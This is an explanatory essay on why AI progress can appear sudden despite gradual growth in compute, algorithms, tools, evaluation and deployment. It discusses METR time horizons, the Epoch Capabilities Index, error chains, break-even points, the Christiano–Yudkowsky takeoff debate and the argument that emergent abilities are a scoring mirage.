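# Why AI progress can look sudden when its inputs grow gradually

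## What counts as a jump in AI progress, and what are its inputs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing software or proving theorems. Most recent progress has come from large language models, which are neural networks (very large sets of adjustable numbers) that learn from text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants and agents.

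Public accounts often present AI progress as a series of shocks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reports that the latest results on one graph moved the mood "from feverish to panicked". The graph comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, and the same story reports that its long-run trend is a doubling roughly every seven months. Most of AI's inputs grow in a similarly regular way, as companies buy more chips, researchers find somewhat better training methods, programmers add tools and more people sign up.

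One explanation for why AI progress looks sudden is that several inputs, each growing gradually, can together push a system past the point where its abilities become useful or visible. Tests and product launches then make the change look more abrupt. If this is right, people who tracked the inputs would have been much less surprised than people who followed the headlines. Otherwise, some jumps came from discoveries that trends in the inputs did not predict.

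### Measuring a jump in years

Testing the explanation requires a definition of "sudden" that doesn't depend on how surprised people were. AI Impacts is a research group that studied older technologies for clues about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrive at once, minus the time that actually passed.

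On a hypothetical test with no maximum score, the best system scores 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 in five successive years. At that rate of 2 points a year, the best score should be 20 in year 6. If it is 42 instead, the gain is 24 points, or twelve years of progress in one year. That is eleven years more than expected, so it counts as an eleven-year discontinuity. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

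What happens after year 6 matters as much as the step itself:

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues: score | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| Level shift: score | 18 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| Acceleration: score | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 54 |
| Jump in use: score | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 30 |
| Jump in use: users (millions) | 1 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 200 |

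In a level shift, the score jumps once and then goes back to gaining 2 points a year. It stays eleven years ahead of the old trend, but the old rate is still the right one for forecasting. In an acceleration, the rate rises, here to 6 points a year, and no single year has to look dramatic. The gain in year 6 equals three years of progress at the old rate, which makes it a two-year discontinuity, well below AI Impacts' lowest class. Even so, by year 11 the accelerating series has overtaken the one that jumped. A series can also jump and then grow faster than before.

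In the last two rows, the system's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, improves by the usual 2 points, exactly on the old trend. But its maker has put it on every phone, and a hundred million people encounter it in one year. They may well feel a shock. Press attention can also jump without a jump in capability.

One drawback of this definition is that the size of a discontinuity depends on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts' tonnage series for Royal Navy ships contains eleven moderate discontinuities if that trend is treated as linear or exponential, and none if it is treated as hyperbolic. Another drawback is that the ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI. On a measure that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000, which no single model release is likely to produce. Months are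 a more practical unit for AI, since a system that arrives eight months early is a big event, even though it would not fall into any of AI Impacts' classes.

Acceleration is harder to establish than a leap, because it takes several data points both before and after the change in pace. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that fits two straight lines and looks for a change in slope, using simulated histories of AI progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration, on average, in 38% of the histories that contained none, which is a good reason to distrust an acceleration that appears on only one chart.

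### The five contributors

Five things contribute to what the public experiences as AI progress. Architecture and training methods, compute, and tools change what a system can do. Evaluation methods change which of its abilities observers see, and how widely it is deployed changes who experiences them.

Architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and what information each part can use. Training methods are the procedures that adjust the network's numbers. A long first stage teaches the model to predict text, and post-training then refines it for particular kinds of work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from post-training. The clearest example is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Ho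 and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

Compute is computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model; inference compute is what the finished model spends on one question or task. Better algorithms can stand in for training compute, and Ho and colleagues put a number on the exchange with a simple equation:

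C = k × log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises, a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F. With k estimated at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. Multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with the old algorithms.

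The same figures imply that raw training compute grew roughly four- to fivefold a year up to late 2025. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which 0.297 came from algorithms. That leaves about 0.25 from compute, which is converted to a growth rate using k = 0.168. Effective compute would then have grown about 25-fold a year. The sixfold estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50, because it is based on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The estimate for raw compute is more certain, since using each family's values separately gives growth of between three and a half and a little over fourfold a year. Either way, the growth is enormous but still gradual, in the sense that it compounds from year to year without needing a leap.

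A model uses tools through a scaffold, the software around it that lets it search, run code, keep notes and try again. With a scaffold, a model can run a program it has written and use the error message to correct mistakes, instead of having to get it right the first time. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and an upgrade to either can raise it.

Evaluation methods are the tests and the effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. A test can only measure progress within its range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both ace WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Scores on either test alone would stay flat for years,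 rise a lot, and then level off.

Deployment reach is the number of people and organisations a system gets to through its release, its price and the products that contain it. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. An ability that is already familiar in one place can therefore seem sudden to people elsewhere when it reaches them.

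### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covers too narrow a range of capability to track progress over several years. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks, 41 of them according to its *Overview*, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index links benchmarks through models that have taken more than one. If models A and B have both taken an easy benchmark, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results connect the two benchmarks, so A can be compared with C.

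Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match the whole table of results. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

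How sudden a gain looks depends partly on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model line that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should climb from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A newspaper could easily report the ARC-AGI gain as a breakthrough.

Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero and no maximum, so only differences between scores are informative, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% better". According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this. He argues that the equal spacing comes from the formula's S-shaped curve, which the fit assumes has the same shape for every benchmark apart from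 shifting and stretching. Other curves would fit about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis grants that the index's broad pattern would survive a change of curve. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging whether one model is ahead of another, but less so for judging whether this year's gain was bigger than last year's.

### The time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, has units that anybody can understand. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. In a reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,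 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks, 29% of which have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

To turn successes and failures into a horizon, METR (2026) fits another S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the probability is 50%. This is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty.

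The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task; the system usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals who were timed were also new to the tasks, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

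METR has changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The growth trend looked a little different after it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026), and by May it was warning on its website that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

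### One trend, two shapes

On a chart, the ECI tends to rise in a straight line, while the time horizon, in hours, curves upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and the data mostly support this. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly five ECI points when the index launched.

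If the best model gains a steady 15 points a year, its horizon doubles three times each year, going from 1 hour to 8 hours to 64 over two years. The horizon grows by 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. At the first year's rate, those 56 hours would have taken eight years, so the discontinuity calculation gives a seven-year discontinuity. The next year would bring another. These discontinuities disappear when the hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, because the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

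In a real example from Lewis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, or six to seven ECI points, which is far easier to believe.

Even on a logarithmic chart, a small improvement can look like a jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on the chart. A series of models can seem to leap as it passes through the 2-to-30-minute range, even though its success rates have hardly changed.

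These problems affect claims of acceleration most, because changing the axis changes how a line bends. Finding the same bend in both measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Testers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and Lewis suspects that a change in the kind of test they were writing could have bent both lines.

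## How can several gradual improvements combine into a sudden one?

Multiplying gradual improvements makes progress fast, but it doesn't make it sudden. Suppose the usefulness of an AI system depends on the product of five factors, each growing 30% a year. The product then grows by 1.3^5, or about 3.7-fold, every year. Somebody who tracked only one factor would badly underestimate the pace. But the growth is steady, at about 12% a month, and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

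Adding up independent improvements makes the curve even smoother, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. If a year's progress is the sum of four independent discoveries, and the standard deviation of their sizes equals their average size, then the yearly total has a standard deviation of half its average. With 100 discoveries a year, that falls to a tenth. This only works if the discoveries are independent, and a chip shortage, for instance, would slow everyone's work at once.

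A jump therefore needs something that turns a smooth rise into an abrupt one. The plausible causes are long chains of steps, bottlenecks, break-even points, and improvements that developers hold back and release together.

### Chains of steps

If a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair its mistakes, it gets two steps right with probability p × p and n steps right with probability p^n. Here is what happens as the error rate halves four times:

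| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | 0% | 17 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 0% | 34 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 |

Accuracy on a single step goes from 96% to 99.75%, which looks like polishing. Success on the 100-step task goes from 2% to 78%.

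The last column comes from setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms, so that n × ln p = ln 0.5, and therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For small error rates, ln p is very close to minus the error rate, so n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

Different inputs can contribute to the same fall in errors. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 4% of steps and never corrects them, so it finishes 2% of 100-step tasks. A better model that makes half as many mistakes would finish 13%. The old model would also finish 13% with a checking tool that fixes half of its mistakes. With both improvements, uncorrected mistakes fall to 1% of steps and the system finishes 37%. Either improvement alone adds less than 12 percentage points, but together they add 35.

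*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Each gain in step accuracy is smaller than the last (2 points, then 1, then a half), while the length of task the system can finish keeps doubling.

They also tested how well models carry out steps when planning and knowledge aren't required. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Every turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, the open model Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

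A second test measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate was constant, the formula puts their accuracy per step at about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. A test of single additions could hardly have distinguished them, although GPT-5 did 18 times as many as Gemini. The task is artificial, since the additions don't have to be done in order and real work offers a choice of actions and chances to undo mistakes.

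Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the time horizon doubles over the same period, whether it is set at 50% or 80% success.

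At that pace, under Ord's model, an agent reaches 80% success on tasks of a given length about one year after it reaches 50%, 90% after about two years, and 99% after about four. People with different standards for reliability would therefore date the arrival of the same ability years apart.

### Is the error rate constant?

The constant error rate is the weakest assumption here, and the dictionary experiment is evidence against it. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model went on to make. Increasing model size didn't fix this, but the reasoning models they tested weren't affected.

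METR's data seem to point the other way. Hamilton (2026) fitted them with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

probability of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the human time for the task, s sets the overall error rate, and κ sets the direction of change. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. When κ is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in his February 2026 retraction, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". But the data are thin. METR's own curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that their estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability differ 20-fold.

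Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds. An agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work on one kind, and never fails on the other. It will succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56.25% of three-hour tasks. It fails in the first hour on a quarter of attempts, in the second on a sixth of those remaining, and in the third on a tenth. The agent seems to grow more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

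*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves in general that a horizon curve of the kind METR and Hamilton fit can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however good the data. Zhao also gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seem to account for much of the effect. So a long task can't be treated as two short ones in a row, and p^n is best read as a rough guide.

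This affects how long the rise takes, and so how sudden it looks. Under the simple formula, a system has to cut its error rate about 22-fold, or four and a half halvings, to go from 10% success to 90%. The same is true for tasks of any length, so longer tasks become feasible later, but their success rates rise no faster. At one halving every seven months, the rise takes about two and a half years. On Hamilton's curve, with κ at 0.6 and the horizon doubling at the same pace, it takes more than four years, at least for the average over a suite of tasks.

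Chains can therefore explain why an ability goes from nearly useless to dependable within a few years of steady progress. A change over a weekend requires a sharper threshold. Sometimes the scoring rule creates one by giving no credit for partial progress, but the work itself also has thresholds.

### Bottlenecks

Unlike a chain of similar steps, most jobs combine different kinds of work, and AI improves at them at different speeds. The standard model of such jobs is the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993. He named it after the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks, so one badly done task ruins the value of all the others.

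Suppose a system for settling insurance claims has to read the documents, apply the policy, work out the payment and enter it in the insurer's database. Over five years, its reliability on each of the first three tasks climbs from 50% to 95%. But it has no access to the database, so it settles no claims. Then an engineer connects it, and in its first week it settles 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, of claims. If the engineer had connected it five years earlier, people would have seen that share rise gradually from 13% to 86%.

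The jump in this example depends on two conditions that won't always hold. First, the missing part was quick to supply. If access to the database had improved by a few points a year, the share of claims settled would have risen gradually too. Second, everything else was ready. If reading had still been at 40%, the same connection would have raised the share of claims settled to only 36%. Removing one bottleneck will often bring only a modest gain, because another then limits the result.

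*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the O-ring model to AI, using a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. A machine that takes over one task leaves the worker more time for the rest, so the value of automating a task depends on which others the firm has automated. Sometimes the firm does best by automating either several tasks together or none, and adoption then happens in steps even though the machines improve smoothly.

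The order of the tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study work done as a sequence of steps, where AI can take over a series of neighbouring ones. They show that giving AI a step that a person does better can be worthwhile if the step is part of such a series. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side.

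Suppose an AI system handles every step of a sequence except one in the middle. A person spends 25 minutes on that step, 15 catching up on what the system has done and 10 doing the work. If the system did the step itself, someone would have to spend an average of 40 minutes repairing the result. As the system improves, the repair time falls to 35 minutes, then 30, then 26, but the firm keeps using a person, which is still quicker. When the repair time reaches 24 minutes, the firm gives the step to the system, and people no longer do any of the steps, even though this last improvement was no bigger than the earlier ones.

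### Break-even points

The same switch from no to yes occurs when somebody decides whether to use an unreliable system at all. Let S be the time that a success saves, F the time that a failure costs, and p the probability of success. The average gain from each attempt is

pS − (1 − p)F

This is positive when pS is greater than (1 − p)F. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(S + F) > F, so delegating pays when

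p > F / (S + F)

Suppose a task takes an analyst 60 minutes. Explaining it to an AI agent and checking the result takes 10, so a success saves 50 minutes. A failure wastes those 10 minutes and another 40 spent fixing the agent's mistakes, for a loss of 50, so the agent must succeed more than half the time to save time on average. If the task has 100 steps and the agent errs on 1% of them, it succeeds 37% of the time and the analyst loses an average of 13 minutes per task. If it errs on 0.5%, it succeeds 61% of the time and the analyst gains an average of 11 minutes. An analyst who keeps track should therefore go from never using the agent to always using it when its accuracy per step improves by half a percentage point.

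The break-even point can also move. If a good automatic check exposes failures early, so that each wastes 15 minutes of the analyst's time instead of 50, delegating breaks even at a success rate of only 23%. A better model and a better checking tool therefore narrow the same gap, because the model raises p and the tool lowers the break-even point. Programming is an obvious candidate for this, since tests can often expose a faulty program within minutes. When failures waste far more time, the break-even point is much higher, reaching 95% if each one wastes 950 minutes.

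That variety is also the main reason to doubt that break-even points cause sudden changes across a whole economy. Each person's switch is abrupt, but people with different break-even points switch at different times. If those points were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share of people using the agent would equal its success rate. A surge requires many people to have similar break-even points, as programmers might, or to change their minds at the same time. The second seems quite likely to me, because few people retest a tool every month. Someone who gave up on the agent when it succeeded 37% of the time may not try again until a colleague recommends it at 78%.

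### Improvements held back and released together

Developers improve their models all the time but release the improvements in batches. A company might find twenty small improvements in a year, each a 5% gain, and put them all into its next model. Together they multiply to a gain of 1.05^20, or about 2.65-fold. The public sees this gain all at once when the model is released, although the company's researchers saw it build up over the year.

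On its own, releasing accumulated improvements together makes progress follow the old trend in steps rather than depart from it. By AI Impacts' measure, a year's worth of progress that arrives after a year's wait is not a discontinuity. Competition makes the steps smaller. If six companies are about equally good and each releases one model a year, at evenly spaced dates, the best public model improves every two months.

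Releasing improvements in batches has a larger effect when combined with the other mechanisms. If one release contains two halvings of the error rate, success on a 100-step task jumps from 2% to 37% in a day, because nobody outside the company uses the intermediate version that succeeds 13% of the time. If the release also crosses a common break-even point or supplies a missing part, a year of ordinary progress can change what people do within a week.

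### Does a slightly worse version come first?

All four mechanisms allow for warning signs, since someone could in principle have seen the error rate falling or the parts getting ready. Researchers who worry about very powerful AI have argued for years over whether there will be such signs of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one.

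Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first, because it is easier to build than the full version and nearly as valuable. If many people are trying, one of them will build and profit from the worse version before anybody builds the better one. Christiano therefore expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

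Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to the essay in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that there are always precursors, but objected that a precursor with nearly all of the technology may have almost none of the effect, so change can still be discontinuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost self-sustaining but of little use as a source of power. The Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, but these did not fly 80% as well as their successful aircraft.

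In the reactor, a tiny change can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. With a factor of 0.999, a reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations. With 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. But a reactor takes off quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. If each round of AI improving AI took a month, growth at a factor of 1.001 would be almost imperceptible for decades. The analogy supports a sharp threshold, but the speed of growth beyond it depends on how long each round takes and how far the factor is above 1.

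Yudkowsky's other main argument is that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs has much less than 95% of the ability. His favourite evidence is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's, although humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere near it. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build things, so that ability could change abruptly as a side effect of something else. Engineers, he argued, aim directly at usefulness and would look early for any missing insight that valuable. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

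The reply correctly shows that such a change is possible, but it gives little indication of how often engineers will run into one. The two men agree that technology mostly advances by small steps. They disagree about whether the second-best version is worth having, and the answer varies from case to case. Nobody can sell power from a reactor that is 99.9% of the way to sustaining itself. In the table of chains, by contrast, a system with a 2% error rate per step fails most 100-step tasks but completes 82% of 10-step ones. As long as the short tasks are worth money, there is a market for the weaker system, and its customers will expect the stronger one. Christiano's argument therefore works better for abilities of this kind than for those where only the complete result has any value.

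Economic statistics can't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both predict a smooth curve for output until very late. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, points out that British output follows a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, which Christiano's supporters can cite as a precedent. But Yudkowsky also expects output to stay on trend until a sudden end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep most new abilities from showing up in it.

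### How lumpy is innovation?

The economist Robin Hanson calls a field "lumpy" if a few large advances account for most of its progress. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research on innovation as showing that most innovation consists of many little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while. He adds that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field if one measures it by how often other papers cite each paper. When Yudkowsky offered one of the Go-playing programs as a counterexample, Hanson answered that one big advance should change the estimate of how lumpy progress is no more than one big earthquake changes the estimate of how often earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

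Hanson himself raised a weakness in the citation argument. Researchers may cite papers according to how the papers rank within a field, so that the best paper of the year gets about the same share of citations whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest. Citation distributions would then look the same in every field, even if progress were much lumpier in some fields than in others. Hanson thought this unlikely, but citation counts alone don't rule it out.

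*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes lumps of innovation, which are large single advances, from lumps of task, which are jobs that don't divide neatly into separate parts. Hanson was discussing a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to take the form of many narrow services, such as translation or planning, instead of one system that does everything. Drexler's critics doubt this because many complex jobs don't divide that way. If they are right, people could see large steps in AI progress even if every innovation were small, because a system that can do only part of an indivisible job, like the insurance claims, is worth little until it can do all of it.

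### Why benchmark scores rise smoothly

Progress on benchmarks is puzzling for both camps. People looking back over a decade of work on a benchmark can often name only a handful of advances that made much difference. We would expect those advances to show up as jumps in the best score, yet it usually climbs fairly evenly.

Some explanations suggest that progress really is gradual. Training a model depends on many things besides the network's design, such as chips, software and data, and people improve them all at the same time. Big ideas may also be rarer than they seem in hindsight, and most of the gain may come from many small, forgotten ones. A new method often starts out worse than the old one. By the time its inventors have worked out the details, it may be only slightly better, and its advantage then emerges over several years.

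Another explanation for the smooth trend is that researchers want to publish a record, and have little reason to push the score further once they have beaten the old one. Batch normalisation, a technique from 2015 that makes neural networks much easier to train, cut the best error rate on the image-recognition test ImageNet from 4.94% to 4.82%. Removing it from later networks would have raised their error rates by far more than that. In this case the trend reflects when researchers chose to stop, and it would be a poor guide to what a project could achieve with a large budget and a reason to push an idea as far as it would go.

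A total can also rise smoothly while its parts change abruptly. *Straight lines on graphs*, by the METR researcher Joel Becker (joelbkr), starts from the assumption that AI's abilities in different fields are at very different levels but improve at similar rates. Becker doesn't take this literally, though he was struck by how similar the rates were when his colleagues measured time horizons in several fields. If it is roughly true, fields reach their break-even points at different dates. Programmers might see their work change within a year, and accountants might see the same three years later, while an average over all fields rises steadily. An accountant who looked only at accounting would have had little warning, but one who had watched what happened to the programmers, and knew how far behind accounting was, could have made a reasonable guess at the date.

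## How far do evaluation methods create the appearance of a jump?

A score can jump even when the system being tested has improved no faster than usual. Researchers have argued about how often this happens since 2022, when a group mostly from Google described "emergent abilities" in large language models.

The argument starts from the fact that a language model's average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, text and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a model that gave that token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

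In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which scores did not rise as smoothly as the loss fell. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

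Flat scores had already misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without the change of architecture they had proposed, just by being bigger, with 540 billion parameters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to a list of 137 emergent abilities.

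### Harsh scoring rules

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Their model uses the same arithmetic as the chains of steps in the previous section. If the loss per token is ℓ, the chance of getting one token right is

p = e^(−ℓ)

and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes far more evenly.

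Take a hypothetical family of models that add large numbers. The answers have ten digits, each digit is one token, and the loss falls by the same factor (about 3.2) with every tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Chance of getting one digit right | 14% | 53% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
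| Chance of getting all ten right | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 53% | 82% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 8.6 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first tenfold increase removes almost four wrong digits, more than any later one. But if only a perfect answer earns a point, the score rises from 0% to 0.2%, and a 100-question test would probably show zero both times. The next two increases together remove about four wrong digits and raise the score from 0.2% to 53%.

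Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only an exact match counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect.

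Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Only four of its 39 preferred scoring rules had produced a reported emergent ability, and two of those rules accounted for over 92% of such abilities. One was exact match, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right multiple-choice option and nothing otherwise. LaMDA's jumps under the second rule disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values.

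Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild photographs suddenly.

The image experiment proves that a harsh scoring rule is enough to produce a jump. It doesn't prove that every reported jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't ruling out real emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this didn't help predict when the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer was more optimistic about prediction. According to Stanford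 HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he expected that if AI ever matched humans in general, "we should be able to see it coming".

Smooth curves alone don't show that a jump is only an artifact of scoring, because the harsher scoring rule is often the one that matches what people need. The model with 10 billion parameters in the table gets more than eight digits in ten right, yet 86% of its sums are wrong, so an accountant couldn't use it. The exact score therefore better describes how useful the model is, though the graded score gives better warning of improvement. Forecasting usefulness requires both scores and an estimate of how one depends on the other.

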